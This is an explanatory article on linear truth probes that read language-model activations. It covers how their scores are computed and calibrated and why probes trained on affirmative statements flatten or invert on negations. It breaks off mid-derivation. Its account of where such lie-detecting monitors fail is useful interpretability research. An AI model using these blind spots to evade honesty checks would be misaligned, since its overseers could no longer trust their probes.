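# How truth probes score negated, conjunctive and disjunctive statements, and whether the scores can be read as probabilities

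## What a truth probe is and how its calibration is measured

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a language model. After the model processes a statement, the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the statement is to be true. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, then apply it to others. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the text alone is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Researchers build probes because the model's internal activity may be a better one.

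The practice took its present form when Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA on the activations of two models with about seven billion weights each. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, on sentences of which half were true. SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Most later probes are linear, meaning they compute little more than a weighted sum of the activations, and "truth probe" without qualification means a linear probe.

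### From a sentence to a probability

To process the statement "The city of Paris is in France," a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's vector. Every token therefore has its own vector at each layer.

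The probe's only input is the activation vector, *a*, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) take this vector from layer 12, at the last token of the statement. They chose that layer because the separation between true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group, was greatest there.

The last token is the natural place to look because information in these models flows only from left to right, so the vector over "Paris" cannot depend on "France", which comes later. Marks and Tegmark (2023) also report experimental support in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They then swapped in single vectors from a second run, in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and checked whether the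 verdict shifted. Three groups of vectors shifted it: those over the city name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those that already held the answer. Truth probes usually read from the second group. The exact position within that group matters a little. Over the last word instead of the full stop, Marks and Tegmark sometimes found the vectors grouped by the word itself, so that all the sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

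The probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the products and a constant:

score = w·a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

This is the probe score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

probe probability = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the vector had three entries instead of 4,096, with a = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, −0.4, 0.6) and b = −0.2, the score would be 3.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 3.5, and the probe probability would be 0.97. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 that Paris is in France.

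*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier with thousands of weights could produce a truth signal by itself. The paper replaced all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on the randomized model. On held-out statements about animals, the probes ranked true statements above false ones little or no better than chance (AUROC, defined below, between 0.50 and 0.58). With the real weights, all four ranked them perfectly. The signal therefore comes from the model's training, though this test doesn't establish what it is a signal of.

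### Where the weights come from

Training a probe requires labelled statements. A typical dataset is Marks and Tegmark's "cities", which Bürger and colleagues reused. It contains 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some with the right country and some with a wrong one. The researchers run each sentence through the model, save the resulting activation vector aᵢ, and pair it with a label yᵢ, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Most papers train the probe on these pairs in one of two ways.

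Logistic regression searches for the w and b that minimise

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ],  where pᵢ = σ(w·aᵢ + b).

The loss is 0.03 when the probe gives a true statement a probability of 0.97, and 3.5 when it gives a false statement the same probability, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. In principle, minimizing this loss is a good way to get calibrated probabilities. But the probe's input usually has more dimensions than there are training statements. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,496 statements, some choice of weights will almost certainly separate the training data perfectly, and doubling those weights always lowers the loss further. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. In practice, researchers limit this by adding a penalty on large weights, and the probe's confidence depends partly on how strong a penalty they choose.

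Marks and Tegmark had a different complaint, about the direction of w. On perfectly separable data logistic regression settles on the boundary with the widest margin, and if some other feature of the sentences overlaps with truth, w will tilt away from the truth direction to avoid it. Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. Average the activation vectors of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and take the difference:

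θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p(a) = σ(θ·a)

They subtract the dataset's overall mean from the activations first, so the formula has no b. For test statements from the same dataset as the training data they use a corrected version,

p(a) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ a),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean, and dividing by it compensates for the overlapping features.

Both formulas output a number between 0 and 1, but the plain formula's output is hard to justify as a probability because it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation also doubles θ, so every score θ·a quadruples. The statements stay in the same order, but their probabilities become far more extreme. The corrected formula does not have this problem. It gives exactly the right probabilities if the true and false activations are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance,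 though these are strong assumptions. Marks and Tegmark needed only the sign of the score to sort statements into true and false, so they did not need accurate probabilities. Bürger and colleagues, who also tested the mass-mean probe, gave it a constant b by running a logistic regression on the one-dimensional scores θ·a.

### Four measurements on eight statements

SAPLMA gave the true statement "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" a score of 0.64. We can't tell from one statement whether a probe is calibrated, because that statement is either true or false. We need a pool of statements, and about 64% of those that score about 0.64 should be true. Here is a small pool with invented probe probabilities.

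| Statement | Label | Probe probability |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 0.97 |
| The city of Lima is in Peru. | true | 0.95 |
| The Spanish word "gato" means "cat". | true | 0.93 |
| Copper is a metal. | true | 0.91 |
| The city of Toronto is in Brazil. | false | 0.88 |
| The city of Oslo is in Kenya. | false | 0.84 |
| The Spanish word "perro" means "table". | false | 0.76 |
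| The Moon is larger than the Earth. | false | 0.44 |

*Accuracy* is the share of statements whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, normally 0.5. All four true statements score above 0.5, but so do three of the four false ones, so the probe classifies five of the eight correctly, an accuracy of 62.5%.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one. Four true and four false statements make 16 pairs, and the true statement scores higher in all 16, so AUROC is 1.0, the maximum. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A value near 0.5 means the scores hardly distinguish true from false (flattening), and a value below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher (inversion).

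*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed by sorting the statements into bins by probability, finding the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of true statements, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. With bins of width 0.1, the top bin has four statements, all true, with an average probability of 0.94, so the gap is 0.06. The next bin has two statements, both false, with an average of 0.86, which is also the gap. The other two false statements are in separate bins, with gaps of 0.76 and 0.44. The ECE is (4 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.86 + 0.76 + 0.44) / 8 = 0.395. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) gives 0.05 as the usual upper limit for a well-calibrated classifier.

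The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the label, so lower is better. "Paris" contributes (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009, "Toronto" contributes (0 − 0.88)² = 0.77, and the average over all eight statements is 0.283. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement gets 0.25, which is better than this probe's score even though this probe ranks the statements perfectly.

The probe has an offset error. It ranks the eight statements correctly but scores them all too high. Subtracting 2.15 from each score puts the threshold between "copper" and "Toronto", which raises accuracy to 100% and lowers the Brier score to 0.12. ECE falls only to 0.32, because the probabilities are now too close to 0.5 for statements that separate this cleanly ("copper" gets 0.54). This is a separate error in the spread of the scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the shift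 leaves it unchanged and it can't detect either error.

ECE also depends on how statements are binned. Putting all eight original statements in a single bin lowers it from 0.395 to 0.335 with no change in the probe. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites this dependence, and the bias it can cause, as a reason to prefer the Brier score as a main measure. Published values are hard to compare because Mishra and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Bao and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of statements. ECE also needs to be reported with AUROC or the Brier score, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of exactly zero on a pool that is half true, even though it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

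Offset errors also occur outside toy examples. Azaria and Mitchell ran their SAPLMA classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. At layer 28, its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was only 64%, and it called about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, which averaged 0.88 and raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier and got nearly the same figures (AUROC 0.77, with accuracy of 64% at the 0.5 threshold and 72% at 0.83).

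A new threshold doesn't always fix low accuracy, though. When Servedio and colleagues trained and tested SAPLMA on models' answers to trivia questions, average accuracy stayed below 60% with or without a tuned threshold. The probe seems to have ranked true and false answers poorly, although they report no AUROC for this test. A new threshold helped far more in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), where it raised a probe's accuracy on new data from 14% to 87%. That probe detects whether a video-language model has seen enough to answer, not whether a statement is true. Its ECE was 0.81 before any repair.

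There is less direct evidence on how well truth probes are calibrated than on how well they rank statements. Mishra and colleagues found that rewriting medical statements in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual internet prose, lowered their probes' AUROC by only about 0.10 on average, yet they describe the raw probabilities as "severely miscalibrated". Bao and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved some of their probes' classification on question-answering tasks but worsened the same probes' calibration, which they attributed to overconfidence. An AUROC of 0.98 is therefore no reason to believe that statements scored at 0.9 are true nine times in ten.

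### Polarity

All eight statements in the table are affirmative. Bürger and colleagues use "polarity" for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and they make negated statements by inserting "not". This turns the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" into the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France", and the false claim that the Spanish word "dos" means "enemy" into the true claim that it does not. The label always flips, but the fact at issue stays the same, so anyone who knows that fact can label both sentences. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, so a probe that gives 0.97 to the first Paris sentence should give 0.03 to the second.

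The training procedure doesn't enforce this. Logistic regression fits its probabilities to the labels of the statements it gets, and Azaria and Mitchell, like several teams after them, trained only on affirmative statements. In such a set, other properties can correlate with truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a sentence and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its wording. It was 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities and −0.63 for their negations, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most likely country to come next. A probe that had learned to detect likely wording instead of truth would do very well on the affirmative sentences and fail on the negated ones, and its scores on affirmative statements, calibrated or not, could not reveal the problem. Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail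 on negated ones, so it is unclear what a probe's probabilities mean for a form of statement it wasn't trained on.

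## Tests of affirmative-trained probes on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) provided the first evidence in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the SAPLMA classifier for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA-30b, which has 33 billion weights in 60 layers, and tested the classifier on sentences containing "not". Like the original, it was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It read the vector over the last word of each sentence at layer 52, 56 or 60, all close to the model's output.

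### Facts and companies in LLaMA-30b

Levinstein and Herrmann took their training sentences from Azaria and Mitchell, with 6,084 on six topics (animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions), about half of them true, and 10,000 on capital cities. Nearly all were affirmative, like the true "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and the false "Alan Turing invented the power loom". To test a probe on one topic, they trained it on the other six. They trained ten probes for each topic and layer and kept the most accurate, which probably inflates the accuracy figures a little. Accuracy on affirmative sentences ranged from 69% for elements at layer 52 to 97% for capitals, though the capitals figure is less informative because that set overlaps with the one on cities.

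They then negated some of the sentences about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences in each set are true, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In this table, "near" marks accuracies within six points of 50%.

| Test sentences | Negations in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
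| Scientific facts, affirmative | none | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Scientific facts, negated | none | 37.3% (below) | 37.3% (below) | 40.8% (below) |
| Scientific facts, negated | companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% (near) |
| Companies, affirmative | none | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | none | 43.1% (below) | 46.0% (below, near) | 55.5% (near) |
| Companies, negated | scientific facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

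When the training data contains no negations, five of the six accuracies on negated sentences fall below 50%. The change of topic can't be the reason, because neither the affirmative nor the negated facts were in the training data, yet at layer 56 accuracy was 82% on the affirmative ones and 37% on the negated ones.

An offset error alone can't push accuracy below 50% on a set that is half true. A probe that ranks statements correctly but scores them all far too high calls everything true and is right half the time. At 37% to 41% accuracy, more false statements than true ones must have scored above the threshold, so the scores were inverted, at least around the threshold. Levinstein and Herrmann plotted calibration curves only for affirmative facts, but the accuracies show that the probe's probabilities above 0.5 were badly wrong for negated facts, since fewer than half of the facts it rated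 that high were true.

The company results are harder to interpret. With 550 negated company sentences, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The sentences are "about half true", so a probe that labels them all true, or all false, could also score 46%. The 55.5% at layer 60 could come from flattening, an offset error or weak but correct ranking. An AUROC would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports only accuracy for negated statements.

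The inversion was also far from complete. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify each negated sentence the same way as its affirmative version. Since negation flips the label, a probe with 82% accuracy on affirmative facts would get 18% on negated ones, but the actual figure was 37%. For companies at layer 56, the same calculation gives 23%, and the actual figure was 46%. The comparison is rough because only some of the sentences have negated versions. Still, "not" evidently changed the scores, though too little for the probes to classify most negated sentences correctly.

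Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on data that included negations. To test on negated facts, they trained on all seven affirmative sets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on the 550 negated company sentences. To test on negated companies, they trained on the same affirmative sets and the negated facts. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 63%, which they called "surprisingly poor". They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. But negations made up only about 3% of the training data in the test on facts (550 of some 16,600 sentences). A probe could therefore reach a low loss while handling negations badly, which makes this result weaker evidence than the drop from 82% to 37%.

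One reader also objected to the choice of layers. Commenting on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper that its authors posted online, the reader argued that late layers deal mostly with individual tokens and that a middle layer would be better to probe. Another reported that the best probe for Llama-3.3-70B had read from layer 22 of 80. Neither claim comes from a published experiment, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) confirms that the layer matters. Affirmative-trained probes gave inverted scores on negations in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0) but transferred well in middle layers.

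Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes missed the truth of negated statements in a single model from 2023, but a probe can fail this way even when the language model represents that truth. Bao and colleagues later argued that transfer to negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. In two newer base models, the probes in *Represented but misread* (2026) ranked negated geographic statements perfectly, so those models did contain information about the statements' truth.

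### Simpler statements

Some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences are also hard to label. Levinstein and Herrmann point to one that says humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. When a probe gets such a sentence wrong, the label may be wrong, or the model may not know the fact. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements that are uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough that the model probably knows whether they are true. Six of their datasets consist of such statements in atomic form.

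| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" means "[word]". | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[word]". | 354 |
| larger_than | [number] is larger than [number]. | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | [number] is smaller than [number]. | 1,980 |

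For "cities", Marks and Tegmark took places with more than 500,000 inhabitants, left out city-states and names shared by several listed cities, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each. They drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appears in the true sentences. Otherwise most sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could do well by recognising "China". Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation list by hand and deleted ambiguous words. The number comparisons use fifty-one to ninety-nine without multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

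Replacing "larger" with "smaller" flips the label for the same pair of numbers, just as inserting "not" flips it for the same city and country. Because the sentences in "smaller_than" contain no "not", comparing them with the negated city statements is a way to check whether the word "not" is itself the problem.

These facts are simple enough that people who know them agree on them and can look them up, so the datasets can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

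In the first version of their paper, they plotted the activations of LLaMA-13B at layer 12 and compared the direction that runs from false to true in each dataset. The directions for "cities" and "neg_cities" were roughly at right angles, and those for "larger_than" and "smaller_than" pointed in roughly opposite directions. What this does to a linear probe follows from the formula for its score. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements in a test set, then

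average true score − average false score = w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = |w| |μ⁺ − μ⁻| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the probe's weights and the test set's own direction from false to true. The constant b cancels. At a right angle the cosine is 0 and the average scores are equal, which is flattening. When the directions are opposite, the cosine is −1 and false statements score higher on average, which is inversion. Marks and Tegmark did find that probes trained on "cities" and "larger_than" transferred poorly to "neg_cities" and "smaller_than". The trouble therefore isn't confined to the word "not". It can also appear between two sets of affirmative sentences in which the same pair of items gets opposite labels.

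Part of the error doesn't show up in these tests. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's own mean from its activations, and they note that the affirmative and negated statements would otherwise also be displaced from each other. Any displacement along the probe's weights would shift every negated score by the same amount, which is an offset error. Subtracting the mean removes this error but requires a batch of statements of the same form, preferably with a known share of true ones, which someone scoring a single new sentence doesn't have. Marks and Tegmark also found that many of their training sets did not determine the best constant b, and they left that problem to future work. Their results are therefore about directions and classification, and provide little evidence about the probabilities a probe would assign to negated statements.

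### Truth and likely wording

The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigns to its wording falls from 0.85 to −0.63 when the city sentences are negated. The reversal is even larger for the translations, where Marks and Tegmark measured 0.95 on "sp_en_trans" and −0.89 on "neg_sp_en_trans", again with LLaMA-2-70B. Smaller models also tend to continue a negated sentence as if "not" were missing. For LLaMA-13B, the most likely continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia".

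These correlations imply how a pure likelihood detector would perform. Suppose that half the statements in each set are true, and that the likelihoods of true and of false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then a correlation r corresponds to a gap between the two averages of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, and AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

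| Dataset | Correlation of truth and likelihood | Implied AUROC of a likelihood detector |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | 0.003 |

The last column is only an estimate, since real likelihoods may not follow normal distributions. But the values for both negated sets are far below 0.5, so a likelihood detector should usually score false statements in these sets higher than true ones, rather than merely fail to separate them.

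### The "likely" control

To check whether their probes were detecting how likely a text is rather than whether it is true, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", with 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim to be judged. LLaMA-13B generated each piece freely, up to 100 tokens long, and the final token was either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these two kinds of text apart did not accurately classify statements in the true/false datasets. In plots, true and false statements separated somewhat, but not completely, along the main directions of variation in "likely".

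They also compared the probes by intervening in the model. They gave it a prompt with several Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one. While the model processed the last statement, they added a probe's direction to the vectors over its end, scaled so that, by the probe's own measure, an average false statement would become an average true one. They measured the difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answer and computed

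NIE = (PD after intervention − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements).

An NIE (normalized indirect effect) of 0 means the intervention did nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. If PD were −0.6 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, raising the false ones to −0.05 would give an NIE of 0.5. For the opposite change, they subtracted the direction from true statements and adapted the formula. The first version of the paper gives these values:

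| Direction learned from | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| likely, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| cities, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| likely, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Marks and Tegmark say the "likely" directions have a much smaller effect than the truth directions. This is right for logistic regression but less convincing for the mass-mean probes, where the "likely" direction works almost as well for making the model treat false statements as true (0.68 against 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B). They also tested the intervention on affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. Repeating it on negated translations would have been a better way to separate truth from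 likelihood.

The classification results are the stronger part of the control. They are evidence that the direction separating likely from unlikely endings is not the one separating true from false statements. A probe trained only on "cities" could still use likelihood, though, because it can combine several features. The two datasets also differ in the token that supplies the probe's input. In "likely", the surprising token comes last, so the input is the vector over that token. In "cities", a full stop follows the surprising country, and the input is the vector over the full stop. A likelihood signal could take a different form there, and a probe trained on "likely" would miss it.

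Likelihood is a poor guide to truth in number comparisons. LLaMA-13B assigns a higher likelihood to the false "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Yet probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with near-perfect accuracy, so they must have learned something more useful than likelihood.

### What an affirmative-trained probe may have learned

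Marks and Tegmark suggest another candidate, "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, as are "gato" and "cat", whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that detects association would do well on affirmative statements and invert its scores on negated ones, as a likelihood detector would. But association is a relation between two items, whereas the text's likelihood depends on the order of the words and everything before them. A feature for association could therefore persist to the end of the sentence even if the probe trained on "likely" didn't find it.

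In plots of LLaMA-2-13B's early layers, the directions from false to true in "cities" and "neg_cities" are opposite. They become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. Marks and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the model first represents something like association and only later a more abstract property that tracks truth in both sets. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a control dataset like "likely". Such a control would need false affirmative sentences about closely associated things, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which an association detector should mistake for true. Association also doesn't explain the number comparisons, which would need a different feature, such as whether the first number is bigger.

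Levinstein and Herrmann raise another possibility, that the probe may detect something narrower than truth, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". They note that a probe for either would have done very well on the original datasets. A detector of "true and contains no negation" would give every negated sentence a low score, label them all false and be right about half the time. That fits the company results near 50%, but not the 37% on scientific facts. A detector of "true and commonly believed" should correctly classify negated versions of well-known facts, so it can't explain the failure.

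Marks and Tegmark also consider whether the model represents the truth of each type of statement along its own direction. If those directions were unrelated, they would be roughly at right angles, and a probe trained on one type would be nearly useless on another. This matches "cities" and "neg_cities" at layer 12 of LLaMA-13B, but not "larger_than" and "smaller_than", whose directions are opposite, or the successful transfer from number comparisons to Spanish.

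They prefer the explanation that the model has both a general truth direction and features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. A probe trained on a single narrow dataset learns some of both, because its training data doesn't separate them. On negated statements, the two then push the score in opposite directions. The probe's scores invert if the unwanted features are stronger, and flatten if the two are about equal. A mixture could also explain why LLaMA-30b's probes got 37% on negated facts, when a probe that ignored "not" would have got about 18%. Bürger and colleagues later described the mixture more precisely, as one direction that keeps its meaning under negation and one that reverses.

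## Why the signal reverses: two truth directions

The explanation in Bürger and colleagues rests on one formula, which approximates the activation vector of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every statement on every topic. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but reverses under negation, so false negated statements lie further along it than true ones.

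| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Egypt. | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Egypt. | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. In the table, t_P has a plus sign in the first and last rows, which both pair Paris with France, and a minus sign in the two rows about Egypt. So t_P tracks whether Paris is in the country named, and t_G tracks whether the sentence is true. A probe trained on affirmative statements may pick up close association or likely wording instead of truth, and both features would behave roughly like t_P.

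Bürger and colleagues compute μ separately for each dataset, although they describe it as the mean for a topic. The affirmative and negated city sentences are two datasets, so μ includes any constant displacement between the two forms, and the formula leaves out offset errors.

They estimate the two vectors by least squares, choosing the t_G and t_P that minimise the summed squared distance between the real activations and the approximated ones. The solution is simple. For the affirmative statements, take half the difference between the average true and the average false activation, averaged over topics, and call it t_A, the affirmative truth direction. Do the same for the negated statements and call the result t_N. According to the formula, t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P, so

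t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2,  t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2.

(This assumes equal numbers of true and false statements in each dataset, and equal numbers from each topic.)

### Evidence from LLaMA3-8B

The main test used layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B and six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had an affirmative and a negated dataset. Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P on five topics, measured how well the directions ranked statements from the sixth, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

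Along t_G, AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, and the reported AUROC for all topics and both polarities together was 0.98. Along t_P, AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The direction learned from affirmative statements, t_A, did not separate true and false negated statements well. AUROC measures ranking, so these figures provide no evidence on calibration.

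On the training topics, a reversal along t_P is partly built in, because least squares assigns to t_P whatever part of the signal reverses. The left-out topic provides a test, because the reversal could have failed to appear there.

Bürger and colleagues also ran a principal-component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each dataset, they subtracted the mean and then averaged the true and false statements separately, which left two vectors. With affirmative datasets only, the first component explained about 60% of the variance and the rest explained far less. With negated datasets added, the first two components together explained more than 60%. The first nearly coincided with t_G (cosine 0.98) and the second with t_P (0.97). Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no significant third component.

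After centring, the averages for true and for false statements in a dataset are exact opposites, so twelve datasets contribute only twelve independent vectors. If those vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, two components would explain 2/12, or 17%, of the variance. The observed figure is well above that, but up to 40% of the truth-related variance may still lie outside the plane of t_G and t_P. Some of this remainder is specific to topics. When Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, a new direction trained on city statements still separated true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, most of which is unrelated to truth.

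### One general direction or two narrow ones

A plane that contains t_G and t_P is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it may seem, because *any* two vectors t_A and t_N can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. Suppose a language model represented the truth of affirmative statements along one vector and the truth of negated statements along another, and the two vectors were equally long, at right angles and otherwise unrelated. The fit would still return a t_G that ranks both kinds of statement correctly and a t_P whose ranking reverses on negated statements. The only unusual result would be that t_G and t_P had the same length.

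Something close to this occurs at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains and found about 0.33 for both. Marks and Tegmark's early plots of LLaMA-13B look the same, with the directions for "cities" and "neg_cities" roughly at right angles. In such a layer, affirmative and negated statements alone can't distinguish one general direction from two narrow ones, so other kinds of statement are needed.

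Number comparisons are the most useful case. The sentences in "larger_than" and "smaller_than" contain no "not", so if LLaMA3-8B had one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, true and false comparisons should separate along t_A. Since t_A is the sum of t_G and t_P, they would then separate along both. Bürger and colleagues found that they separate only along t_G. TTPD, a classifier they built on t_G, correctly labelled 98% and 99% of the two sets without training on any comparisons.

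Their explanation is that the language model sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. In the formula this means p = 0, and the activation reduces to μ + τ t_G. This is also why they prefer to describe the plane with t_G and t_P rather than t_A and t_N. Using t_A and t_N would require classifying each statement as affirmative or negated before applying the matching direction, and the comparisons fit neither category.

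Another explanation also fits the plot. t_P may reflect an association stored in the language model, such as the one between Paris and France or between "gato" and "cat". Comparisons would then lack a t_P component because nothing in particular associates fifty-one with sixty-seven. Testing sentences like "Fifty-one is not larger than sixty-seven" could distinguish the two explanations. Adding "not" should produce a t_P component if p = 0 because nothing in an ordinary comparison marks polarity, but not if t_P depends on stored associations. Bürger and colleagues tested only the two sets without "not".

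The result also may not hold in every language model. In LLaMA-13B, the directions from false to true in the two comparison sets were roughly opposite, but they would have been the same if p were 0 for both. LLaMA-13B probably had a strong additional feature for comparisons, which a t_P fitted to cities and inventors wouldn't capture.

### Other language models

Bürger and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models: LLaMA2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. They report a similar two-dimensional subspace in each, at layers ranging from 12 to about 20. The pattern was less clear in Gemma-7B, where they note that a classifier using both t_G and t_P could be much more accurate than one using t_G alone.

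Two other teams have since used or reproduced the decomposition. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) studied Llama-2-7b with a method that uses pairs of sentences with opposite truth values but needs no truth labels. On the city sentences, they separated directions for the truth of the sentence, the truth of the proposition without its "not", and polarity. t_P tracks the second of these. The polarity direction distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences regardless of truth, and is part of μ in Bürger and colleagues' formula.

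*Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, at layer 49, using cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. AUROC along t_G was 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones, though the paper doesn't describe this as a test on held-out data. On 200 held-out statements, AUROC along t_G ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the 15 models in the study. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements passed, the median share of true statements that passed was only 50%.

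### From two directions to a reversed score

We can use the formula to predict how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will score negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained this way has weights θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(t_G + t_P). Scaling the weights by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so we can replace the 2 with a positive constant c. To score a test statement, we subtract the dataset mean from its activation and take the dot product with the weights.

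For an affirmative statement, the score is

τc (t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τc (|t_G|² + |t_P|² + 2 t_G·t_P).

For a negated statement, it is

τc (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τc (|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

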